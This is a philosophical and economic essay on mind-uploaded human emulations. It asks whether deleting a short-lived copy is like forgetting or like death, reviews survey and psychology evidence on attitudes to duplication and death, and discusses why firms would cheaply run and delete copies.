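*Biological* theories, as Chalmers describes them in *Mind Uploading* (2014), require the survival of a brain or a living organism. On these theories, the human Ruth never became an emulation. They don't directly cover the short-lived copy, who isn't an organism, but the natural extension would tie her existence to a particular run of the program on particular hardware. In that case, she came into existence at 9:00 with memories of somebody else's childhood, and she will end for good at 17:00. Some philosophers also think that only biological systems can be conscious. If they are right, the copy has no experiences, and it is doubtful that her deletion would be anyone's death.

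*Closest-continuer* theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. In Chalmers's example, a scan leaves Dave's brain unharmed, so BioDave, who still has that brain, is the closest continuer. If the scan had destroyed the brain, the closest continuer would have been DigiDave, the emulation. Critics dislike the idea that whether DigiDave is Dave could depend on what happened to a different body. Ruth's fork is harder for these theories because her two continuers are equally close at 9:00. But at 17:00 nobody continues from the copy's final state, so the copy has no continuer.

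According to the *further fact* view, identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* supports this view by asking the reader to imagine dividing from the inside. It seems that one would have to wake up as one offshoot, as the other, or not at all. Parfit thought these were three descriptions of the same outcome. If the further fact view is right, Ruth really is gambling at 8:59, because she could wake up as the offshoot whose work ends at 17:00.

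Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive uploading. He imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for a hundred months. It is hard to say in which month Dave would die, or why it should matter if the process took hours or minutes instead. This is a reasonable case for thinking that a person could move from neurons to software. But it doesn't show that the copy would survive its deletion at 17:00, because each stage of Dave's replacement continues from the one before, while nothing continues from the copy's final state. Someone could therefore be sure that people survive uploading and still regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as death.

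### Is it like forgetting a party?

Hanson compared losing a copy to being too drunk to remember a party. Shulman applies the comparison to replacement, saying that on some views, deleting an emulation and running a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting a night out. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, quotes him as saying that deleting a copy made a few hours ago could usually count as "a rather small loss". The reviewer was unconvinced because each copy would be a fully aware emulation of a human brain with its own identity.

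An obvious objection is that the party-goer, unlike the deleted copy, carries on from the forgotten evening. She wakes up with a hangover and perhaps a bruise, and her brain may have kept more than she realises. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with severe amnesia who refused to shake his hand after he had pricked hers with a hidden pin, although she couldn't remember why. The party-goer wakes up with the same brain, and each of its states during the night grew out of the one before, whereas no later state grows out of the deleted copy's state at 17:00.

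One could remove this difference by imagining a stronger drug that restores the whole brain to exactly its state before the party. A drinker who was halfway through a sentence when the party began would finish it the next morning. But that is an unsaved return to a snapshot, which nobody has ever been through. We can infer little about how people would feel about it from their relaxed attitude to ordinary drunken forgetting.

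The best reply is that none of this changes what is missing the next day. *Fissioning in prospect and retrospect* compares two ways of getting through an unpleasant treatment for a fatal disease. In one, the patient takes a drug afterwards and forgets the experience. In the other, he divides into Lefty, who has a long and happy life, and Righty, who suffers the unpleasantness and is then destroyed. Either way, somebody has a bad few hours that nobody will remember, and somebody with the same long-standing memories and plans lives on happily. The post argues that what matters is whether a future self carries on the person's life story. If that is right, Righty should identify with Lefty's future just as the patient who is about to forget identifies with his own.

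Parfit gave the real example of some sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour and then erase her memory of the second half. During that half-hour she is on a branch line, because the woman who wakes up will remember none of her thoughts. Parfit had taken such pills himself, and people who take them aren't usually terrified during that time.

This is a good argument that the memories lost are the same, but a weaker one that the losses are the same overall, because deletion also prevents the copy's future, which Hanson leaves out. If the party-goer had stayed sober, there would still be one woman the next morning, with a few more memories. If the operator had spared the copy, there would be a second woman, who would go on from 17:00 with a new friend and a plan to leave the firm.

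The pill example could also support the opposite conclusion. Someone might be calm in the second half-hour because she assumes the same brain will wake up tomorrow, in which case her calm doesn't extend to the copy. If she came to believe the two cases are alike, she could decide to stop worrying about deletion or to stop taking the pills.

Another of Parfit's cases is a better model of a harmless fork. A student in a physics exam divides his mind for ten minutes, works on a different calculation in each half, and then reunites the halves. Afterwards he remembers doing both. If an operator could merge the copy's day into the continuing Ruth, she would remember the contract, the suspicion about the accountant and the friendship. But Hanson expected that distinct copies could be merged only once people understood brains well enough to end the age of simple copying.

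### Before the fork, after it, and at the end

At 8:59, Ruth knows from the schedule that one woman will go home this evening with all her memories, and that another will work until 17:00 and then be deleted. On Parfit's view she has what matters in survival, because Relation R links her to somebody with a long future. On Lewis's view her plural wish will come true, at least in the weak sense. On a view that ties her to her hardware, she need not worry if the continuing Ruth stays on the same machine and the copy starts on a new one. Only the further fact view gives her much reason to be nervous. She can expect to go on living, and she might think of the copy's day as extra work that she won't remember.

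Suppose that at 9:01 both women are in identical rooms, each with a sealed envelope containing her job for the day. Until the copy opens hers, she doesn't know which woman she is. Ruth had no such doubt at 8:59, at least on Lewis's account, because there was only one brain to be in. With two women in two rooms, even odds seem fair. If the firm started a thousand short-lived copies that morning, each woman should be almost certain that she is one of them, because only one of the 1,001 women who remember expecting to be home that evening will get there.

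The copy opens the envelope and finds that she is the short-lived one. Deleting her now would destroy only about two minutes of experience, and the continuing Ruth is as much like her as anybody could be. But her expectations have changed completely. She remembers looking forward to dinner, and now she knows that somebody else will eat it.

At 16:59, nothing will continue from the copy's mental state beyond the next sixty seconds. The plan has run exactly as Ruth knew it would, but Ruth at 8:59 had a successor who would go home, and the copy has none. The copy can therefore object to being deleted without being inconsistent, even though she remembers finding the arrangement sensible. Whether Ruth's agreement at 8:59 should bind the copy is a separate, moral question.

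*Fissioning in prospect and retrospect* suggests that this reversal may be left over from a belief in souls. If there are no souls, no momentary stage of a person literally lasts into the future, so Righty isn't losing anything that the patient with amnesia keeps. But the copy's complaint doesn't depend on having a soul. It depends on whether any later mental state continues from hers, which is an ordinary fact about what the computer does next and the kind of fact Relation R is about. She could agree with Parfit that Relation R matters rather than identity, and point out that she won't have Relation R to any later mental state.

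Her best remaining comfort is that the continuing Ruth will carry on the life they shared. How much this comforts her depends on how much of that life they still have in common.

### An hour, a week and a year

Moving the deadline matters mostly at the end. It makes little difference at 8:59, when Ruth hasn't forked yet and still has a successor who goes home, or at 9:01, when the copy has still lost only a minute or two.

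Suppose the operator deletes the copy at 10:00. If Ruth is forty, the copy's hour is about one part in 350,000 of her life so far. The copy has read the contract and had one good idea about it, which she can put in a note to the continuing Ruth. After that, she has almost nothing that the continuing Ruth lacks, so the party comparison is at its most plausible in this case.

After a week, she has worked out what the accountant is hiding. She has quarrelled with her new colleague, made up with him, and started looking forward to a case they are due to work on in the spring. A note can pass on the facts to the continuing Ruth, but she would only be reading about the friendship, since she has never met the man and might not like him.

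After a year, the copy may have moved in with him, and the continuing Ruth may have given up law to look after her mother. Copies start to diverge at the moment of copying, as Hanson noted, and each of these two has since lived a separate year, so two years of experience now lie between them. An archived snapshot doesn't change, so the copy is only one year away from the 9:00 state, but a woman woken from that snapshot wouldn't recognise the man the copy lives with. Someone who lost a year of memory to an illness would consider it a serious injury, and by Hanson's own comparison, deleting the copy after a year is at least as bad.

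A year is only a fortieth of Ruth's life, so by a simple count of memories, nearly all of the copy goes on in her sibling. That count understates the loss, because a person's reasons to go on living mostly concern what she is doing now. The man in the kitchen gives the copy a much better reason to want to be alive next month than her memory of primary school does.

These differences matter most to someone who thinks survival comes in degrees and depends on how much two people share. They would see no sharp line between forgetting and dying, and might accept deletion after an hour but not after a year. On Lewis's account, or on one that ties the copy to her hardware, she dies either way, though her death is a greater loss after a year.

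A copy running at a thousand times human speed lives through a subjective year in under nine hours, so clock time is a poor guide here. An employer's promise never to run a copy past the end of the working day may mean little to her, because she could live through most of a year by then.

### Descendants and siblings

Shulman distinguishes between caring about one's copy-descendants and caring about one's copy-siblings. In his example, A creates B and C and cares equally about both, since both are her descendants. Suppose her concern is for "whoever continues from me." If B inherits exactly that attitude, she cares about whoever continues from B, which doesn't include C. So even with no copying error, A's equal concern for B and C leaves each of them caring about her own future, with no special concern for the other's.

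Shulman points out that if A cares about B and C equally, her preferences are likely to be best satisfied when B and C care about each other equally too. Even somebody who cared only about her own future selves would therefore want to make her descendants care about their siblings as well.

The operator could find out which kind of concern the short-lived copy has by offering, at 16:59, to delete the continuing Ruth instead and let the copy go home. If the copy cares only about her own descendants, she will accept at once. If she cares about her sibling as much as herself, she has no selfish reason to prefer the swap, and she may refuse it because the continuing Ruth has people waiting for her. At 8:59, Ruth might have said that it made no difference which of them went home, as long as one did.

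This also limits what people's views on teletransportation can show, and philosophers are split on that question anyway. Shulman notes that the usual question is about descendants. The traveller who steps out on Mars continues from the state the scanner recorded a few minutes earlier. Someone could be willing to teletransport every day and still consider deletion at 17:00 the end of her life, so being willing to upload is weak evidence of being willing to be a short-lived copy.

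A copy could accept deletion without accepting any of these arguments about survival. Shulman's example is a soldier who would give her life for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies were there to take up her projects and commitments. She needn't think she survives in those copies. A copy of Ruth who felt the same way about her family would see her deletion as death and still accept it.

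### Believing it and feeling it

Even if the copy finds Parfit convincing and believes that the continuing Ruth gives her nearly everything that matters, she may still be afraid. Parfit's traveller believes that he will wake up on Mars, yet he hesitates before he first presses the green button. He presses it because he remembers his wife grinning at his nerves over breakfast. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that changing his mind about identity had made him care less about his own death, but he expected that he would never entirely lose his intuitive belief in the view he had argued against.

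Emulations would have the same trouble. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that they would keep most human desires, including those that no longer served a purpose. The fear of death evolved in animals that had no copies, so selection never favored distinguishing the end of one copy from the end of all of them. Dread of death is more open to argument than the alarm of suffocation because it depends on a belief. But a copy facing deletion would be right to believe "I will end at 17:00" on almost any theory of personal identity. Parfit argues that this ending shouldn't matter much, but that is harder to feel.

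The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes his fear of death from his love of life. As a child he was very afraid of death, and he learned to suppress the fear, which now surfaces only rarely but is still viscerally unpleasant. Thinking about duplicates persuaded him that if somebody made two identical copies of him, there would be no fact about which one was really him. He knows of people who seem to have lost their fear of death by changing their idea of the self, through meditation, drugs or philosophy, and he isn't sure whether they have corrected a mistake or come to value different things.

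Yet Ngo would still strongly prefer an upload that left his brain intact to one that destroyed it. He attributes this more to caution than to fear, because he doesn't understand what he should expect to experience in a universe that contains many copies of him. Chalmers leans towards the view that destructive uploading is survival, but for a similar reason he would hesitate before going through with it. A copy of either man would inherit his hesitation as well as his arguments. If the short-lived copy of Ruth is 90% sure that deletion is only forgetting, then by her own estimate she still has a 10% chance of dying at 17:00. Most people would turn down a job that carried that risk.

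## What does human behaviour suggest about copies facing deletion?

Chalmers and Ngo both think a person might well survive as an upload, yet both would hesitate to become one. Two philosophically minded people aren't enough to show how common that reaction is. Nobody can observe an emulation facing deletion, so the nearest evidence comes from living people. They include people who have imagined being copied, people who deny on religious grounds that they have a lasting self, people who say they would die for somebody else, and people who take a drug knowing they will forget the next hour. Much of this evidence addresses a slightly different question from the one that the short-lived copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, faces at 16:59.

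### What people say about duplicates

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 professional philosophers completed in the autumn of 2020. One question was whether a traveller survives a teletransporter that rebuilds him out of new matter. About 40% answered that he dies, 35% that he survives, and the rest chose neither. Around a thousand of them also answered a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain, and 54% said "death" and 27% "survival". Philosophers tended to give the same answer to both questions (the correlation was 0.65). Uploading presumably drew more pessimistic answers because some philosophers would accept a new body of flesh but doubt that software could be a person.

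Opinions on the teletransporter hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. In a comparable set of departments, 36% chose survival in both years, while the share choosing death rose from 31% to 34%. The survey first asked about uploading in 2020. Only 23% of the philosophers invited that year completed the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers could correct for little besides gender and specialism, and those corrections shifted the uploading answers by less than half a percentage point.

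The teletransporter and uploading questions are both about copy-descendants, so they don't test whether a philosopher would take comfort in a copy-sibling. The figures are more useful for guessing who would agree to a scan. People who think uploading kills would mostly refuse unless they were already dying, so early emulations would probably come from the minority who are less worried about it. Even that minority might want a long future, though. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether respondents would choose immortality, 45% said yes and 41% said no. People who would turn down immortality also wouldn't necessarily agree to be deleted the same day.

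People without philosophical training seem quite comfortable with the idea that one person can be in two places at once, which most philosophers consider impossible. In a series of studies published in 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri described cases of duplication, and participants consistently judged that the same person existed in both places. A copy who thought this way could say that Ruth was both at the office and at home. But the participants were judging characters in a story, and someone can believe that she is in two places and still mind very much when an operator is about to delete her from the one she is experiencing.

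In 2008 Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a "copying machine", which was a conjuring trick with two boxes. Children who slept with a particular toy or blanket mostly wanted the original back, and some refused to let the experimenters copy it. In 2012 Hood and Bloom repeated the trick with Nathalia Gjersoe, using a live hamster. Five- and six-year-olds were more likely to agree that the second hamster had the first one's physical peculiarities than its memories.

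An emulation would remember her own childhood, which would give her good evidence against the children's view that a copied hamster might not have the original's memories. Children's attachment to their blankets is a better guide to how she might feel about deletion. A child can accept that a duplicate blanket is exactly like the original and still want the original. A copy might likewise accept that another copy is exactly like her and still want to survive herself.

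### Approving of somebody else's upload

Psychologists in Helsinki have studied attitudes to uploading more directly. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 Americans and Finns. Participants read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When they have finished, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how acceptable his behaviour was.

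In one of the studies, with 221 visitors to a Finnish public library, the researchers varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating or stopped along with his brain. This made no detectable difference to people's approval. In another, with 160 visitors, it didn't matter whether he moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

People who were more anxious about death approved slightly more of uploading, and the researchers concluded that participants saw it as a way to extend life. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The link appeared in only one sample, and it lost statistical significance once the researchers added measures of disgust to the analysis. They also report that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading. But they describe high scores on the questionnaire as meaning that a person accepts suicide, which would reverse the result.

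The most consistent predictors of approval of mind upload were less obviously related to death. People who liked science fiction approved more, while people who cared about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters approved less. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo said his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and still couldn't make sense of it.

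A later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), gave much the same story to 1,007 people and compared their responses by their beliefs about the afterlife. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.6 among those who thought the soul or personality ends with the body, 4.2 among the uncertain and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved a little less, whatever they believed about the afterlife.

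These participants were all judging whether a stranger had acted morally. Someone may think the scientist did nothing wrong and still refuse to do what he did, or disapprove and secretly want to do it. A bigger problem for our purposes is that the 2023 study deliberately used a story in which the scientist's body dies, so that readers wouldn't start thinking about two copies of the same mind. Ruth's copy spends her whole working day in the situation the study left out. At most, this work suggests that people don't much mind the end of an earlier version of somebody when a later version wakes up and carries on from it.

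### Monastics who deny the self

Parfit wrote that he cared less about his own death after he changed his mind about personal identity. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues looked for the same effect in Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India, who reject a lasting self as part of their religion. They compared the monastics' answers with those of lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi and Americans.

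The monastics professed the doctrine. The researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Americans averaged 79 and the monastics 6. All 60 monastics answered 0 for five years ahead. When given a list of possible reasons not to fear death, about 95% of monastics chose the absence of a lasting self, compared with 9% of nonreligious Americans and none of the American Christians.

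Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 Buddhist monastics, filled in a questionnaire about what would frighten them if they were going to die in a year. On the four of its 31 items that concerned the destruction of the self or the personality, the monastics' average fear was 5.7 out of 7, and no other group averaged more than 3.7. The researchers had also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, and the scholars' average was 2.2. The monastics' total scores were similar to those of most other groups, so their extra fear was specifically about annihilation, which Buddhist doctrine is supposed to relieve.

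In another task, more than a thousand people imagined they had six months to live and owned one dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They could give it to a stranger with the same disease who was "very much like" them. Among monastics, 72% said they would keep the dose even if the stranger stood to gain more than five years. Between 26% and 34% of the Hindus and Americans said the same.

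This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a copy could reason her way out of fear. The monastics had studied their doctrine, lived among people who shared it and used it deliberately against the fear of death. If a theory of identity reliably calmed people, their doctrine should have calmed them. Ruth's copy might therefore still be afraid, even if Ruth had studied Parfit for years before her scan and the copy woke up with everything she had learned.

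Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics believe the doctrine in one sense and not in another. When a person remembers her first kiss, it seems to her that it happened to *her*, whatever she thinks about selves, and imagining next year works in a similar way. The researchers suggest that memory and imagination keep producing this feeling and that argument can't stop it. Buddhist philosophers themselves say that reflection can remove a belief in the self, but that only prolonged meditation can remove an innate grasping at self. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show whether meditation would have helped. The monastics' beliefs may even have made them worse off, because they expected an afterlife as much as the other groups did but perhaps didn't expect to be the ones who would enjoy it. A copy has Ruth's memories and can picture next week, so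 she would presumably have the same persistent feeling of being someone in particular.

There are other possible explanations. People who are unusually frightened of annihilation may be drawn to monasteries in the first place. Training that dwells on impermanence may keep the thought of death vivid. Someone who has learned that there is no self to destroy could read the items about "destruction of the self" in an odd way, although the 30 scholars seem to have understood them as intended. In the medicine task, the monastics may have been more honest than the other participants, or they may have thought that their own lives would do more good than a stranger's. Nichols and colleagues consider a fluke unlikely because they sampled two monasteries and the results of the two tasks agreed, but they studied only one Buddhist tradition. They also compared groups at a single time, so they can't tell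 whether the doctrine raised anyone's fear.

The monastics were also imagining an ordinary death, after which nobody would remember their lives from the inside. Ruth's copy has a consolation they lacked, because it knows that Ruth will live on with the same forty years of memories. The study therefore counts heavily against the hope that denying the self will remove the fear of death, but less heavily against the hope that knowing someone with the same memories will survive can remove it.

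Other research on religion suggests that a real prospect of more life may reduce fear of death more than a doctrine does. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* cites a 2021 review by Jong that found the link between religious belief and fear of death to be weak or nonexistent. It also cites experiments by Vail and colleagues (2020), in which the idea of medically extending life reduced atheists' fear of death but the idea of an immortal soul did not. If copies are anything like those atheists, an operator who wanted a calm copy would do better to offer to archive her than to give her doctrines to read.

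### Dying for somebody very like oneself

A frightened copy might still accept deletion for her family's sake, like Shulman's soldier. Psychologists who study extreme self-sacrifice call a visceral feeling of oneness with a group or another person *identity fusion*. In the simplest test, people choose from pictures in which a small circle representing them overlaps to different degrees with a large circle representing the group. Those who choose the picture with the small circle wholly inside the large one count as fused.

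In 2010 William Swann and colleagues asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley that would kill five compatriots unless somebody jumped in front of it. Participants who were fused with Spain endorsed jumping, and the others were reluctant. The fused participants also endorsed jumping to save other Europeans, but not Americans. In another version, a fellow Spaniard was about to jump to his death to kill several terrorists, and fused participants endorsed pushing him aside and jumping themselves.

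Like the soldier, these people accepted that they would die and thought it worthwhile. But nobody in the experiment had to jump, and people often overestimate their own generosity. In a 2012 study by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, volunteers could give up money to spare another person painful electric shocks. Those who faced the real choice kept considerably more of the money than those who only imagined it. People may well overestimate their willingness to die in the same way.

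Some people who are fused with a group risk their lives for it. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war and found that front-line fighters felt as closely bonded to their battalions as to their families. Fighting together may have created the bond, so the survey can't show that fusion made them fight. Unlike a short-lived copy, each fighter also had some chance of surviving.

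Acts of rescue are a poor guide for a different reason. The copy has until 17:00 to think over what to do, whereas rescuers mostly describe acting at once, without thinking it over. David Rand and Ziv Epstein found this when they examined interviews with people who had won medals for risking their lives to save others.

Identical twins are the closest thing to copy-siblings that exists. Alexandra Vázquez and colleagues (2017) compared them with fraternal twins, who are also the same age and grow up together but share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Across three studies, identical twins felt more fused with each other, wanted more to spend time together, and were more willing to forgive and make sacrifices for each other. Differences in fusion statistically accounted for much of the difference in the other measures. The usual evolutionary explanation is that helping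 a close relative helps one's own genes, but identical twins may simply like being around someone so similar.

Twins have made sacrifices for each other too. In 1954 Ronald Herrick gave a kidney to his identical twin, Richard, in the first successful kidney transplant. The donor had to be an identical twin because surgeons had no good way to stop a patient's body from rejecting anyone else's organ. Ronald took a serious risk, but he expected to survive, and he lived to be 79.

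Identical twins are closer than fraternal twins, but this may not mean that copies would be closer still, even though they share decades of memories as well as genes. Twins also grow up together. Ruth's copy knows everything about the continuing Ruth's childhood, but the two of them have never met, so they have never kept a secret for each other or made up after a quarrel. They would agree about politics and about how to draft an indemnity clause, but they would still both want the flat. Vázquez and colleagues also measured only whether identical twins are *more* willing to make sacrifices than fraternal twins. That result is compatible with hardly any identical twins being willing to accept a scheduled death so that the other could carry on as normal.

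### Sedation that leaves no memory

Ordinary people sometimes arrange to forget an experience. For a colonoscopy or a painful dental procedure, doctors often give midazolam, a sedative that interferes with forming new memories. The patient may be awake enough to answer questions and complain, but by evening she remembers little or nothing of the procedure.

Many patients seem to want this gap in memory, rather than merely accepting it for the sake of the surgery. In a 1999 study by Alex Macario and colleagues, 101 surgical patients ranked the unwanted outcomes of anaesthesia. They rated remembering part of the operation, even without pain, as worse than shivering or a sore throat, but not as bad as vomiting.

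This fits Hanson's comparison with a forgotten party and makes Ruth's calm at 8:59 easy to believe. But the patients gave their opinions as people who would go home afterwards. We can't learn from their answers how a patient feels during the procedure, when she knows that nobody will remember what she is thinking.

Asking the patient wouldn't quite settle it, because midazolam also relieves anxiety and may be keeping her calm. The same doubt applies to Parfit's sleeping pills, which were meant to make him drowsy. An unsedated copy would have no drug to calm it. The patient and the party-goer also expect to wake up the next day.

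Permanent amnesia tests the idea that memory makes people care about their future. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not recall any event in his life or picture events in his future. Yet when Donna Kwan and colleagues (2012) offered him choices between a small sum soon and a larger sum later, he valued the later money much as healthy people do. So a person can take an interest in her future without being able to imagine it. This complicates Nichols and colleagues' explanation of the monastics' fear, although choosing between sums of money is very different from facing death. It also makes it less likely that an operator could make a copy indifferent to her future just by damaging her memory.

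### Which evidence comes closest?

At 16:59, Ruth's copy faces a real and certain end. Someone very like her will carry on, but not from her present state. No group of living people is in that position, but some groups share parts of it.

| Evidence, closest first | Whose ending is it? | Does somebody very similar carry on? | Is it real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation without memory | The patient's own, but only of an hour's memories | Yes, the patient herself | Yes |
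| Identical twins' willingness to make sacrifices | The twin's own, where the sacrifice is fatal | Yes, without shared memories | Mostly imagined |
| Monastics' fear of death | The monastic's own | No | Imagined, but the fear may be real |
| Identity fusion | The participant's own | No, but the group does | Imagined, except among fighters |
| Philosophers on teletransporters and uploading | A hypothetical traveller's | Yes, and continues from his last state | Imagined |
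| Approval of uploading | A fictional scientist's | Yes, and continues from his last state | Imagined |

The order is debatable, and someone who thinks fear matters more than similarity would put the monastics first. The top two kinds of evidence suggest a different reaction from the third. Patients happily schedule an hour they won't remember and twins will give up a good deal for each other, but the monastics fear annihilation despite everything they believe. The same copy could show all three reactions. She might agree to the arrangement in the morning, wish her sibling well all day and be terrified by late afternoon.

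Researchers could learn more without building an emulation, starting with a cheap survey that describes Ruth's day and randomly assigns each participant a point in it. One group would answer as Ruth before the fork, another as the copy who has just opened her envelope, and a third as the copy with a minute left. Participants would say whether the deletion should go ahead and whether they would swap places with the continuing Ruth. Researchers could also vary whether the copy had lived for an hour, a week or a year. Identical twins would be worth recruiting separately, because they have some experience of being one of two very similar people.

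The survey would still collect only predictions. A better experiment would use patients who were going to have midazolam anyway. Before taking the drug, each patient would agree to wear an uncomfortably tight but harmless cuff for as long as she could bear it, earning money for each minute to spend the next day. Once the drug was working, the researchers would remind a randomly chosen half of the patients that they would remember none of this. They would then tell all the patients that they could take the cuff off whenever they liked. Because both halves had taken the same drug, its calming effect couldn't explain a difference between them. The reminded patients would face a choice a little like the copy's, between their own comfort now and the interests of a woman who will remember nothing about it. If they took the cuff off sooner than the others, that would be a reason to trust what Ruth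 says at 8:59 less.

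## Why would it pay to delete copies, and what would it cost to keep them?

The short-lived copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, has to end at 17:00 only because her firm gains by ending her. That gain depends mostly on the price of her hardware, because emulations would probably earn very little more than their hardware costs.

### How wages fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages begins with Ruth, an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her. An investor offers to pay for a copy. Ruth would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. Ruth might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well, the copy could even borrow the price of her hardware, repay the loan out of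 her wages and still live above the minimum.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little, and copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level that Ruth would accept on a copy's behalf. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones can supply as many lawyers as the market will take, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Human workers can't multiply like this because each one takes decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of Ruth can start drafting as soon as there is a machine to run her on.

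The lower limit on an emulation's pay is the *subsistence wage*, which just covers the hardware and services it needs to keep running. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of that cost by the time a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. Shulman describes how, as long as an emulation earns more than the rent on its hardware, somebody will start another one, so rents rise and wages fall until the two are equal.

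All this assumes that people are free to make copies. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

Near subsistence, Ruth's copy costs the firm about the same whether the copy is an employee or a slave. Bostrom points out that a free worker on a subsistence wage spends all of it on necessities, which a slave's owner would also have to buy. When the economist Bryan Caplan criticised Hanson's book at Econlib (2016), Hanson similarly told a reader that emulations cost money whether or not anybody pays them. If Ruth's copy sits idle from 17:00 to 18:00, the firm loses whatever another copy would have earned on that machine.

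### A fresh copy for every short task

People do their best work when they are rested, undistracted and not yet bored. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when she was at her best. For Ruth, that might be 9:40 on a Tuesday after a good night's sleep. For each short task, the firm starts a copy from that snapshot, collects her work and gives the machine to the next copy. For a longer job, one copy first reads the whole file. The firm then takes a new snapshot of her and starts several copies from it, each to draft one clause.

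Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. He cites research on sleep loss, rest breaks and errors by doctors on long shifts. This research is good reason to think that performance varies a lot, but he doesn't use it to calculate the gain.

Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, which roughly matches simple arithmetic. An emulation who works 8 hours in every 24 occupies a machine for three hours per hour of work. One who works 12 hours, as Hanson expects most to do, occupies it for two hours. Fresh copies run one after another can keep the machine working all the time, because none of them needs to sleep. For a much larger gain, Ruth's best hour would also have to be far better than her average working hour, which may be true of mathematicians but seems less likely for receptionists.

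Bostrom makes the same point about sleep in his discussion of "casual death" in *Superintelligence*, and adds that a firm might also end copies because demand has fallen or because it has trained a better worker to copy. The main disadvantage, he notes, is that a fresh copy has forgotten everything her predecessor learned. A customer service agent may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, but an author couldn't write a book if she forgot the previous chapters every night.

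One reader of Caplan's review imagined switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching the chef off again. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. By 17:00, Ruth's copy has learned that the client's accountant is hiding something. She can put that in a memo, but she can't easily write down her sense of when the accountant is lying. So firms would probably use short-lived copies for self-contained tasks and keep some workers running for jobs that reward experience. Bostrom suggests combining the two by letting a few workers learn continuously for years and making each day's copies from the best of them.

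Where short-lived copies are suitable, firms would find it hard to ignore the chance to halve their hardware costs. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a firm whose lawyers need twice as much hardware can't match its rivals' prices. Shulman argues that even a modest advantage in productivity could let one line of emulations outbid the others for the hardware they all need to exist.

### Training a thousand copies and keeping one

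Shulman expects more important gains from training. A firm could start thousands or millions of copies of Ruth, teach each one differently, test them all and use the best as the template for the next generation. It would delete the others to free their hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive.

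Suppose, for illustration, that the productivity of trained copies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the average. The best of a thousand copies would typically be about 16% more productive than the average copy, and the best of a million about 24%. Training a thousand times as many copies adds only eight percentage points, but if the firm then runs a million copies of the best one, that gain adds as much output as 80,000 average workers. Hanson therefore expects employers to want trainees whose results vary a lot and workers whose results hardly vary.

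The estimate is a little too high, because the copy with the highest score may have been lucky on the day of the test. The firm can reduce this error by testing several copies of each leading candidate.

Deleting a trainee would destroy much more than deleting a copy made for a short task. A copy who drafts one clause loses an hour, whereas a trainee deleted for coming second might lose several years of study.

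### Replacing workers before they change

An employer can investigate a snapshot much more thoroughly than it can a human job applicant. Shulman describes giving copies exhaustive psychological tests, placing them in staged situations and observing their software directly. The results apply to every copy that starts from that snapshot, but they become less reliable as the copies have new experiences. Deleting each copy after a short time keeps the workers similar to the snapshot the employer tested. Shulman imagines a government staffing its army, police force and bureaucracy this way, and notes that it could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

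Bostrom similarly suggests resetting emulations in sensitive positions frequently, so they have no time to plan a conspiracy. He pictures a worker who wakes up remembering years of training, a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech. Whoever prepares the snapshot can choose the mood every copy starts the day in.

Resets can also protect secrets. In Shulman's example, two states that have a treaty but don't trust each other could let each other's inspectors look at almost everything, as long as the inspectors were regularly reset to an earlier snapshot and forgot what they had seen. Hanson describes police copies who search private data and report only the crimes they find. He also describes a "safe", a sealed computer in which two copies can discuss confidential information and which outputs only a yes or a no. A rival firm might let a copy of Ruth read its accounts inside such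 a safe if she could only tell her own firm afterwards whether to sign.

### What a reluctant copy would cost

A copy who minds being deleted is more expensive to employ. The firm would gain from using her if the hardware it saved was worth more than all of the following together:

- the useful things she has learned, which a fresh copy wouldn't know
- any extra pay she demands
- the cost of screening snapshots for people who will cooperate
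- the cost of supervising her
- poor work as the end approaches

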